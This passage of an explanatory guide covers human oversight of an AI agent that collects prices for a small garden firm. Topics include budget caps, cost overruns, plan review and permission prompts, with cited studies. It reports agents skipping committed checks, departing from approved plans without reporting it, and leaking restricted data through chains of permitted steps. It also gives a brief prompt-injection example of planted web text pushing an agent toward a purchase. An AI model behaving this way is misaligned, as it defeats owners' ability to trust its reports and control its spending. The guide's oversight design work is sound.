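These runs were also nearly identical, so the test shows how the race works but not how often it happens. Without a lock, the three calls together stay within the cap only if it is at least 69, so a developer who tests with a generous budget may never see the problem.

Khan's software uses a feature of the programming language Rust to stop the faulty version from compiling, so a developer can't forget the protection. But the lock in the table was written in ordinary Python and held the cap just as well. For a single agent, a four-line counter was enough. The owner of a small firm needs to check that the harness either locks the balance or splits it.

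Budget software can have mistakes too. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a library that subtracts a subagent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a subagent minus $500 would have raised the parent's allowance by $500. It also let runs continue after they had used up their dollar budget. Sikaroudi has since fixed both errors. Before the real run, the garden firm can check for this kind of failure by setting the cap to $5, giving the agent a task that costs more, and seeing whether it stops.

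### Sixty-three reported overruns

Nobody knows how often agents overrun their budgets, but Khan has collected 63 confirmed cases, dated 2023 to April 2026, from 21 open-source projects. Khan started with agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, and kept those that offered a budget setting or had a fault report about runaway costs. Khan then searched those projects' fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway".

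This method finds overruns that people have already complained about, so, as Khan acknowledges, it can show that the problem recurs but not how common it is. As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without budget-related search terms and found candidate reports in 12 of them, though only one person classified the reports. The main collection also leaves out closed products and failures that users never reported in public.

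Khan sorted the 63 cases by cause, together with 47 related reports such as requests for a missing budget feature. In the largest group, 27 of the 110, agents kept retrying something. Another 11 involved work handed to several agents at once, as in the subagent race. These counts are rough, because two people who classified the reports independently agreed only moderately on the causes.

The largest loss was about $2,150. In another case, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because the tool got stuck in a loop of compacting its own history. Khan remarks that nobody prevented any of the overruns before a user had paid for them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people rarely file fault reports about overruns that were prevented.

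### Asking the agent what the rest will cost

A cap stops a hopeless run only after the money is gone. An agent that could predict early that it wouldn't finish could save part of the budget, and Lin and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They first recorded an agent working through a task without a budget constraint. Then, for each turn, they showed the same model the record up to that point, including the cost so far, and asked it to give a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. Since they knew how the run had ended, they could check every answer. They used five models and four kinds of task: box-pushing puzzles, research questions, repairs to real software, and managing a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space.

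In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Their ranges were also often wrong. In successful software repairs, even the best model's range contained the true remaining cost only 44% of the time. How well a model did a task was only weakly correlated with how well it predicted the task's cost.

In runs that eventually failed, the models' warnings came late. After using 60% of the budget, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time. Their confidence dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

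Still, if the harness had stopped each run the first time the model declared the task impossible, it would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. This would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The savings come only from the 37% to 58% of failed runs in which the model gave such a warning. They were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero on the research questions, where runs were short. Lin and colleagues calculated these figures from finished runs of models available in early 2026, so the results may differ for newer models or for agents that estimate as they work.

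For the garden firm, it makes sense to treat "impossible" as a reason to pause the run and ask the owner. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of the owner's attention instead of ending a run that might have succeeded. The owner can also check the agent's estimate by extending past spending in a straight line, which in the warehouse task often predicted the money needed about as well as the models did.

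### Telling the agent its limit

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent economises when it knows its budget, by having it repair small faulty programs. In each turn the agent submitted a complete program and learned how many hidden tests the program passed. When a cap applied, it was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, and the harness blocked any call that could exceed it.

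The experiment varied whether the harness enforced the cap and whether the prompt mentioned it. Any extra sentence can change what a model does, so one group received a placebo sentence of similar length, which mentioned only that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations. Each group had 544 runs, four for each of 136 tasks.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Cap enforced | Programs repaired | Tokens per repaired program |
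|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| The budget | No | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Unrelated sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 992 |
| The budget | Yes | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Announcing the budget showed no benefit over a placebo, which was an unrelated sentence. The announcement raised the success rate under the cap by 4.4 percentage points, while the placebo raised it by 7.2 points. Compared with the placebo, announcing the budget lowered success by 2.8 points (95% confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7). A countdown of the remaining tokens in every turn didn't help either, and neither did other wordings.

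This result may not apply to an agent like the garden firm's. The agents in the experiment ran on fairly small open models and had few ways to save. They couldn't rent a cheaper machine, skip a difficult shop or use fewer subagents. The price agent can do all of these, and telling it the budget is easy, so the owner may as well do so. But the owner shouldn't expect this to keep spending down.

Enforcement had a much larger effect. It made each repaired program about twelve times cheaper, but the share of programs repaired fell by 20 points. On a second, smaller set of tasks, the success rate was 63.0% when the cap allowed one attempt and 82.4% when it allowed four. A tight cap therefore improves efficiency but leaves more work unfinished. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) make a related complaint in *Teaming Up with AI* that AI providers' usage limits leave users paying for answers that break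 off halfway.

The owner can reduce that waste by keeping part of the budget for an orderly finish. In the garden firm's case, the harness could stop new jobs once spending reaches $2,700. The agent would then use the last $300 to save its data, shut down its machines and report what is missing.

### When the agent asks for more money

Some runs that reach the cap are worth continuing, so the agent needs a way to request a larger budget. Each request is a checkpoint, but the owner is inclined to approve it because most of the budget is gone and a little more might rescue the project. The spent money is gone whether or not the owner approves, so the owner only has to decide whether the remaining work is worth what it will still cost.

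Suppose that on the fourth day the agent has spent $2,700 and filled in 1,200 of the 2,000 products. It has $300 left and asks for another $600. So far each product has cost $2.25 on average, and at that rate the remaining 800 will cost $1,800, twice what the agent would have. The agent may still be right if much of the early spending went on setting things up. It may also be far too optimistic, if it has left the most difficult shops until last. Before deciding, the owner should ask for:

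- the spending so far, taken from the providers' records, including machines that are still running and money held for unfinished jobs;
- the finished rows of the database, with their source pages, so that the owner can check a few;
- a low and a high estimate for the rest, with a reason if either is below the average cost so far;
- an explanation of what used up the original budget, and what the agent will do differently;
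- a description of what the firm will have if the answer is no.

The first two items matter most because the owner can check them without trusting the agent's account. Because the models were so optimistic in Lin and colleagues' tests, the owner should plan around the larger of the high estimate and the straight-line figure.

The owner can also approve the money in instalments, for example by releasing $150 and checking whether the next 200 products cost less each than the first 1,200 did. A running total of everything approved helps, because three requests for $500 each seem modest but together raise the budget by half. The machines should stop while a request is waiting. Otherwise, if the agent sends a request at midnight and the owner answers at 8 a.m., ten machines at $1 an hour each will use up another $80.

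### Signed mandates for purchases

Purchases need a different kind of limit, because a single order can bind the firm to a contract. Under the garden firm's current rules, the owner makes every payment by hand. Payment standards for agents offer an alternative called a mandate, a digital statement of what the agent may buy. The owner signs it with a cryptographic key, so a merchant or bank can verify who authorised it and that nobody has altered it since.

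The September 2025 version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a cart mandate when the buyer is present and an intent mandate when the buyer isn't. With a cart mandate, the merchant fixes the items and the price, and the buyer signs for exactly that basket. With an intent mandate, the buyer signs in advance for a purchase under conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent completes it later. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

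For example, the owner could sign an intent mandate for one price list from a named publisher, for at most $150, before Friday. If text planted on a web page persuades the agent to order a $400 subscription, the mandate won't cover it. But the agent could still buy last year's price list for $140, which meets every condition. If a mandate allows several purchases, someone also has to track the agent's total spending, because the signature proves only what the owner agreed to. Mandates also don't limit metered bills for machines and tokens. A signed record may still help settle who is liable for a disputed purchase.

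### Loops, cheap damage and money badly spent

Caps work best against loops and uncontrolled scaling, where the harm is the spending itself. At its average rate, the agent on DN42 would have used up a $50 budget in about eleven minutes. A cap that took effect immediately would have stopped it then, even if no one understood what it was doing or why.

Many harmful actions cost almost nothing. A single command deleted PocketOS's database, and logging in to the competitor's trade portal would cost the garden firm a fraction of a cent. A budget small enough to prevent such actions would be too small for the agent to do its work, so permissions have to block them instead.

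A cap also can't make the agent spend the money well. The price agent could spend $2,900 on the four most difficult shops and leave the other eight almost empty while staying within its budget. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen that compared two ways of dividing a budget among the agents working on a project. In one, a model chose the division. In the other, the model only estimated how much quality each task would gain from more money, and an ordinary algorithm calculated the best division. The algorithm's division preserved more of the quality of a run with no budget limit. Its advantage grew as projects became harder and as the budget shrank from 80% to 30% of what an unrestricted run would use.

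The garden firm can do something similar on a small scale. The agent estimates what each of the twelve shops will cost, and the owner, who knows which competitors matter most, decides how much each is worth and sets a limit for it. This is easiest before the agent starts, while the whole budget is still available.

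## Reviewing the plan before work starts

The owner needs some idea of how the agent plans to do the work before dividing the budget among the shops, and a plan review can provide it. Claude Code and Codex have a plan mode for this, in which the agent explores the material, drafts a plan and waits for approval before it changes anything. Correcting a misunderstanding at this point takes a few minutes, while correcting it on the fourth day could cost most of the $3,000.

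### A weak plan and a stronger one

Suppose the garden firm's agent proposes this:

1. Research the twelve competitors' shops.
2. Collect all prices, with subagents working in parallel.
3. Retry blocked sites by other means.
4. Clean and verify the data.
5. Deliver the database. Estimated cost: $2,800.

The plan commits the agent to very little, but a busy owner might well approve it because nothing in it is obviously wrong. The owner could ask whether "prices" include delivery, what "other means" are, and what the agent will verify the data against. The single figure of $2,800 isn't broken down by step, and it is higher than the $2,700 at which the harness stops new jobs. The plan also gives no condition under which the agent would stop and ask.

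*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes a tool that makes coding agents write plans a person can challenge. Each plan opens with the expected result, what is out of scope, and which sources the agent could not inspect. Each important assumption comes with evidence, a check that will test it, or a statement of what happens if it is false. For major decisions, the plan lists the alternatives the agent rejected. Each phase ends with yes-or-no checks, some of which only a person may mark as passed.

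An agent that spends money and affects outsiders needs a few more entries, including a budget line for each step. A stronger plan for the price database might look like this, though the owner can still object to every line:

| Part of the plan | What the agent proposes | A possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Goal as understood | Current prices, without delivery, for 2,000 products at twelve shops; no stock levels or reviews | Customers compare prices including delivery |
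| Assumptions | Ten shops show prices without a login (checked); two blocked the test request. Part numbers identify matching products (not checked) | The firm's own-brand tools have no shared part numbers |
| Steps and budget | Trial on two shops, $200; the other ten, $1,700; matching products, $500; checking, $300; orderly finish, $300 | The trial uses the two easiest shops, so it won't show what the others will cost |
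| Tools | Web gateway, ten rented machines, three subagents, project database | Ten machines seem too many |
| Outside parties | Twelve shops, each receiving at most one request every ten seconds from all subagents together | One shop also supplies the firm's spare parts, and the owner wants to ask it first |
| Irreversible steps | None; the owner sends all emails and makes all purchases | Nobody can take back a request to a shop, so the rate limit has to work from the start |
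| Stopping conditions | Skip and report any shop that blocks automated visitors; pause if the trial costs more than $300 | If five shops drop out, the database may not be worth finishing |
| Final check | Compare 50 prices with the live pages; at least 48 must match | The owner should choose the 50, not the agent |

The owner needs only arithmetic to object to the number of machines. If each product has one page per shop, visiting a shop's 2,000 pages at ten seconds each takes about five and a half hours. One machine could visit all twelve shops in parallel in that time, so the owner can ask why the plan needs the other nine.

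Several of the other objections depend on things only the owner knows. One software practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". An agent can't find such facts by searching harder, but it can ask about them. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, describes some developers who have the agent interview them for missing details before it finishes the plan. Others have several agents draft the plan and look for gaps where the drafts disagree.

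### Errors that appear only after approval

A reviewer can catch whatever is already wrong in the plan, such as a mistaken goal, work nobody asked for, money budgeted for the wrong things or a missing constraint. The reviewer can't check the details of later actions, because the agent hasn't chosen them yet. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. In 235 of the 717 cases where the plan had the highest quality rating, the result was still wrong. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong detail. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step.

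A correct plan can still lead to a bad result. In one example, an agent had a correct plan for a trip to Japan but usually picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. At most 6% of the trips were correct when the agent carried out the plan without supervision, compared with 22% to 23% when people could correct each action.

Plan review also misses facts the agent has yet to discover and choices the plan doesn't mention. If a shop shows both a regular price and a members' price, the agent has to record one of them. When the plan doesn't say which, the owner can't object to that choice during the review.

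### How well people judge plans

He and colleagues also tested whether people could tell good plans from bad ones. They divided participants into four groups, based on whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the agent's actions afterwards. Three of the six tasks began with a flawed plan. For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome.

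Among people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan and 81% to 97% trusted each sound one, so their trust was almost useless as a guide to quality. Letting people edit the plans didn't help, since trust matched the plan's quality about half the time in all four groups. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look reliable.

The scoring was strict in places. The flawed credit card plan still led to the right payment in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was not foolish. A currency task gives clearer evidence. One step of its plan combined two transactions, although a tutorial had explained that the agent could perform only one action per step. Unless someone split that step, the agent always dropped one of the transactions, yet 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it.

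Editing fixed 10% to 13% of the currency tasks, but it lowered the average quality of plans from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. Part of that decline was unavoidable, because three of the plans were already perfect and any substantive change could only make them worse. But editing also led to worse results. In an alarm-setting task with automatic execution, correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan.

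The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now long out of date, and the participants had little at stake. Newer models write better plans, but rarer flaws in more polished plans may be even harder to notice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) later tested a web-browsing agent and found that people who could edit the plan still missed small errors that spoiled the result.

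According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users pay more attention to plans, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one only to get a revision. The figures don't show whether users rejected the right plans. Rates also differ between tools. Felder and colleagues cite an earlier system, HULA, whose users approved 82% of its plans.

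Even professionals often don't read plans closely. Six of the ten practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them, or moving on without reviewing them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One practitioner read at most a page, and later found that reading a skipped section would have saved half an hour.

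Felder and colleagues then tested whether a better format helps. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex:

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
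| Requests about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |

The format directed people towards more important questions but more than doubled the review time. The developers also became more willing to let the agent proceed unsupervised, which is a risk because their scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly. When agents carried out all 32 plans, every resulting program passed the researchers' tests, so the tests could not show whether the longer review improved the software. The tests were also lenient, since one program passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile parts.

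For the garden firm, ten extra minutes of review is a small effort compared with a $3,000 budget. The owner could use that time to check the goal, the assumptions and the budget lines, which are the parts a non-programmer can judge best, and leave sound technical steps alone.

### When the agent leaves the plan

Some people keep relying on the plan after they approve it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 and identified five who treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done. One said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what happened in between. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, and most gave their agents small tasks, in which a plan has little time to go out of date.

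An approved plan is usually only text in the model's prompt. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of coding agents repairing software, most of them with some version of a four-step plan: find the fault, write a test that reproduces it, repair the code, and check the repair. How closely the agent followed the plan depended on the model. GPT-5 mini, for example, usually skipped writing the test. On a harder set of tasks, compliance fell by 13% on average. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and led to more successful repairs.

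Liu and colleagues found that a good plan improved a model's results, but a poor one made them worse than having no plan. Even adding sensible steps could hurt results if they didn't fit the way the model normally worked. The researchers used older models and supplied the plan themselves, so agents may more closely follow plans they write themselves.

Felder and colleagues provide some evidence on newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They traced 51 commitments that developers had added during review and found that the agents kept 42. With Waypoint, which also told the agent to record evidence for each check, agents kept 31 of 33. With ordinary plan mode they kept 11 of 18, and six of the seven failures involved tests, final verification or delivery in small steps. The numbers are small and the two sets of commitments differed, but checks are easy to skip because the finished product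 can look the same without them. The garden firm's owner should ask for the results of the planned checks, since the plan doesn't prove that the agent performed them.

### Triggers for a new approval

Leaving the plan is sometimes right. If a shop redesigns its site, an agent that kept to the old steps would waste money. The difficulty is that the owner approved one plan and the agent may now be following another. Felder and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever the scope, assumptions or evidence behind a plan change. The garden firm needs more concrete triggers:

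| Change | Example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or account | A paid service for getting past blocked pages | The harness, which refuses tools outside the approved list |
| New recipient or outside party | A price-comparison site | The web gateway |
| Budget line exceeded by a set share | Matching products passes $625 instead of $500 | The harness, if it tracks each line separately |
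| Dropped condition | Prices without a source page or date | An automatic count of incomplete rows |
| Smaller goal | 1,400 products instead of 2,000 | The agent's report, or the owner at a milestone review |
| False assumption | Part numbers don't identify matching products | The agent's report, or the owner at a milestone review |

As with permissions, it is safer where possible to have software outside the model check that the agent is following the plan, because an agent that has departed from the plan may not notice or report it.

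Every trigger also causes interruptions, and budget lines cause the most. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents also underestimate their token use before a run. *TokenCast* (2026) reports that token use can differ by up to 30 times between runs of the same task, so many overruns will be ordinary variation. If the owner sets a separate line for each of the twelve shops, and each has a 30% chance of going more than a quarter over budget, the owner should expect three or four pauses. If the overruns are independent, the chance of a run without any pauses is only about 1.4%.

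The owner can be lenient about overruns on individual budget lines, because the hard cap still limits the total. For example, the harness could pause only when a line is both 25% and $100 over its limit. A dropped condition or a new recipient should always trigger a review, because staying within the budget doesn't limit the harm these changes could cause.

Reviewers can also prevent some interruptions by approving alternatives in advance. If the approved plan tells the agent to skip a shop that blocks it, the agent doesn't need to ask permission. When a question does come up, the harness can pause only the affected work while the other subagents continue.

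As with requests for more money, small changes add up, so the owner should compare each new version with the original approved plan. Otherwise the agent could drop 100 products at a time until the database covers only 600.

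## Approving single actions during the run

Once the owner has approved the plan, the agent starts work, and under the garden firm's rules it needs approval for a few of its actions. Users of coding agents get many more such requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

These figures suggest carelessness but don't prove it, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. One reviewer refuses all ten, along with 60 harmless requests that look odd. Another refuses 70 harmless requests and approves all ten harmful ones. Both approve 93% of the requests. They differ in the share of harmful requests they approve, but nobody can calculate that share without knowing which requests were harmful.

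### How often people approve harmful requests

Researchers can measure that share by planting harmful requests. The testers in Anthropic's coding study approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose.

Other studies found lower rates. The people whom Yan asked about every action approved overreach 40% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 21% for a public post announcing that the user was travelling to 88% for a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would welcome that call, so some of these approvals may reflect a different view of what counts as overreach. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players made 409,000 decisions under time pressure.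 They approved about a third of the threats, but they knew to expect threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats.

The settings differ too much to compare the rates directly, but the highest rate comes from the setting closest to ordinary work, where a single dangerous command appeared without warning among routine ones.

Anthropic also used a model to grade sessions of real work that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The people who used manual approval may have been doing different work, so the approval method may not have caused the difference.

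People who check an agent's output carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code can't catch all of these actions, because a command that deletes data or reads a password file may leave no trace in it. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but a survey can't establish whether that is the reason.

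### When the request itself looks harmless

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out the reason it is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, it asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

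The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer who checks each of these will find nothing wrong. The reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the restriction in the original request, the step that copied the raw rows, and the attachment the agent is about to send.

This is a cumulative violation, like the three subagents' combined requests to one small shop. Hossain and colleagues contrast it with a local violation, which is visible in the request itself, such as a request to send a file to someone the user has ruled out. Showing the recipient clearly exposes that kind of violation, but it doesn't help with the invoice file, which is going to the right person.

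### Four ways to ask the same question

To test how much the prompt matters, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing. The workflows had up to 12 steps. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about violations, for 960 decisions in total.

The first interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the tool call's exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a complete log of events in time order. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and showed a summary of their combined effect above the buttons.

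| Interface | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The share of violations they approved was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt. The ledger, which states the combined effect, lowered it by another 8.3 points, but this gain is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as workflow length, Hossain and colleagues estimated it at 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. So the ledger may be no better than the log at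 preventing harmful approvals, though it did seem to save a few seconds per decision.

The ledger did not help people catch violations that depended on several linked steps. They approved 7 of 30 with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to describe how information passes through several files, and suggest showing the chain step by step. People using the ledger also approved 7 of 40 local violations.

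Compared with the conventional prompt, the ledger roughly doubled the time per decision and led people to refuse more harmless requests. People using it approved 37 fewer violations and refused only seven more harmless requests, which looks like a good trade in a study where half of the requests were violations, far more than in normal use. If only 1% of requests were harmful and the same approval rates held, people using the ledger would stop about three more harmful actions per 1,000 requests, but they would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours reading. The rates probably wouldn't hold, since people pay less attention when violations are rare.

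Hossain and colleagues had only 20 unpaid volunteers per interface and didn't register their analysis in advance. Their results support using detailed prompts for a few consequential actions much more strongly than using them for every action.

### What the prompt should contain

Hossain and colleagues designed the ledger to restate the user's limit, show the exact action, state the combined effect, and link the evidence.

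Suppose the price agent drafts an email asking a publisher for a quote on a ready-made price list. It attaches a file called products.csv so the publisher can see which products the firm needs. The owner has told the agent never to share what the firm pays its suppliers, but the product list has a column of purchase costs, and the agent has copied it into the attachment. The owner sends all emails by hand, but pressing "send" is an approval too, and an owner who reads only the message may miss the problem. A prompt that follows the four rules might look like this:

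| Rule | What the owner sees |
|---|---|
| Restate the limit | The owner's own words: "Never share what we pay our suppliers" |
| Show the exact action | Send this draft, with products.csv attached, to the publisher's sales address |
| State the combined effect | The attachment contains purchase costs from the firm's product list; sending it would give them to the publisher |
| Link the evidence | Links to the step that read the product list and the step that wrote the file, a preview of its rows, and a note of anything the harness did not record |

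The owner's exact words matter because a paraphrase can lose the restriction, and few people remember exactly what they wrote three days earlier. The description of the action should come from the harness, which holds the pending call, and not from the agent's account of what it intends to do. The third line describes an effect but doesn't label it a violation, so the owner still has to judge whether the limit covers it.

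That line is also the riskiest part of the prompt, because a wrong summary could persuade the owner to approve something that would have looked suspicious from the bare facts alone. The links let the owner check the summary. Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether people notice a wrong summary, but they recommend testing this.

### How software can work out the combined effect

To write the third line, software has to know where the attachment's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues' tracker records every file's ancestry. When the agent writes a new file z′ after reading the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry L of all of them:

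L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

If the agent reads the product list and a page of competitors' prices and then writes products.csv, the tracker includes both sources in the file's ancestry, whether or not the agent copied anything from them. This keeps every sensitive source in the record. Ancestry isn't enough in the invoice case, because a file of totals also descends from the raw rows. The tracker must also check how the agent derived the file.

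Before an important action, the tracker returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. "Unknown" means that part of the record is missing, so the tracker neither clears the action nor reports a violation.

In a test with 120 violations, the tracker identified 95.0% of the local ones and 86.2% of the cumulative ones. It raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. It identified only 60.0% of the cumulative violations without the links between files, and 20.0% without any memory of earlier steps. The test used scripted variants of 24 attack patterns, so detection rates in a real company could be quite different. The results give the garden firm a reason to have the harness record which files each subagent reads and writes, because nobody can reconstruct a file's origins from the final request.

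### Approving exactly what will run

Something can change between the owner's decision and the action. Suppose the owner spots the purchase costs, has the agent remove the column, and then approves the email. While the corrected email waits to go out, a subagent regenerates products.csv from the full product list. The file name, recipient and message are still the ones the owner approved, but the purchase costs are back in the attachment.

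An approval should therefore apply only to the exact arguments the owner saw, including the contents of any file. The harness can enforce this by computing a hash of the contents, a short code that changes if they change, when it shows the prompt and again just before the action runs. If the two hashes differ, the approval lapses and the owner has to decide again.

European payment law has a similar rule. As the European Banking Authority (EBA) explains, when a bank must use strong customer authentication, the code that approves a payment must be specific to its amount and payee. Any change to either invalidates the code. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a later version of the standard for signed mandates, applies the same principle to purchases by agents. When the buyer is present, a hash ties the approval to one checkout, and the merchant must reject the purchase if the hash doesn't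 match. The screen that asks for the buyer's consent must run on predictable code, not a language model, so that the agent can't change what the buyer sees.

For commands, even exact arguments may not be enough, because the same command can have different effects in different places. *Shall We Approve?*, by Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. The approval prompt would be identical in two projects, but each project's settings file determines what "clean" means. In one project the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, while in another it deletes the source code and its history.

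People often miss the danger when a command runs a script whose contents the approval prompt doesn't show. In the scalex.dev game, three commands started a script stored in the project under a familiar name, such as "analyze". Players approved these commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other commands that leaked data or ran hostile code. The game showed the suspicious contents in a history log just above the prompt, but many players apparently didn't read it or didn't understand what it meant. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds the same weakness outside games. In 31 of 290 incident reports, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command without its effects on the user's files.

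Wu and colleagues' trial runs can supply the missing effects. In one recorded case, an agent proposed running a script that supposedly checked a project's dependencies, the outside code it relies on. During the trial, the script read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside addresses. The software reduced the raw record of this activity from 165 kilobytes, which nobody would read at a prompt, to a 3.4-kilobyte report listing those two effects, and the approving model blocked the command. Wu and colleagues wrote these reports for a model, but a shop owner who can't program could also judge "reads the password file and tries to contact an outside address." An approval based on a trial run should lapse if the script changes before the real run.

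### What a yes or a no covers

The simplest approval prompts offer only "allow" and "deny". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists ChatGPT's Actions and the default settings of the agent Manus as examples. The coding agent Devin also lets people attach comments or changes when they review a plan.

Comments are particularly useful when an action is refused. If the garden firm's owner rejects the email to the publisher without explanation, the agent can't tell whether to remove the purchase costs, try another publisher or stop looking for ready-made lists. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach. Otherwise, the owner may have to refuse the same idea several times in different forms, and could approve it by mistake each time.

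An approval can also cover more than the person intended. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect tiredness. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. Clicking "don't ask again" turns a decision about one command into a standing rule for later ones, at a moment when the user mostly wanted to get on with the work.

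### Five harmful requests

Approving 24.2% of violations is much better than approving 55.0%, but, as with the actions that auto mode's classifier misses, even the lower rate adds up over a long run. If a reviewer approves each harmful request with probability p, the chance of approving at least one of n such requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.242 and five requests, the chance of refusing all five is 0.758⁵, or about 25%, so at least one is approved about 75% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to all four of Hossain and colleagues' interfaces.

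| Interface | One harmful request | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55% | 80% | 98% |
| Exact arguments | 43% | 68% | 94% |
| Chronological log | 33% | 54% | 86% |
| Combined effect | 24% | 43% | 75% |

The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent and that p stays the same, but neither is quite true of real reviewers. Some reviewers are consistently careful and others approve nearly everything, which makes it less likely that a given run contains at least one bad approval. In the extreme case, where 24.2% of reviewers approve every harmful request and the rest approve none, the chance stays at 24.2% however many requests there are. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers suggests that tiredness makes a bad approval more likely.

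In Yan's study, 33 of the 35 people with standing rules approved at least one overreaching action during the simulated day. This fits the arithmetic but only weakly supports it, because 31 of them approved the call to the airport, which few people would consider harmful.

To keep the chance of approving any of five harmful requests below 5%, a reviewer would have to approve no more than about 1% of such requests. No group in these studies came close to that rate. It is more realistic to reduce the number of harmful requests that reach the reviewer. The risk of approving a single harmful request with a conventional prompt is 55%, compared with a 75% risk of approving at least one of five with the best interface. This favours firm limits on the agent's permissions over better prompts wherever the owner can decide in advance what to allow.

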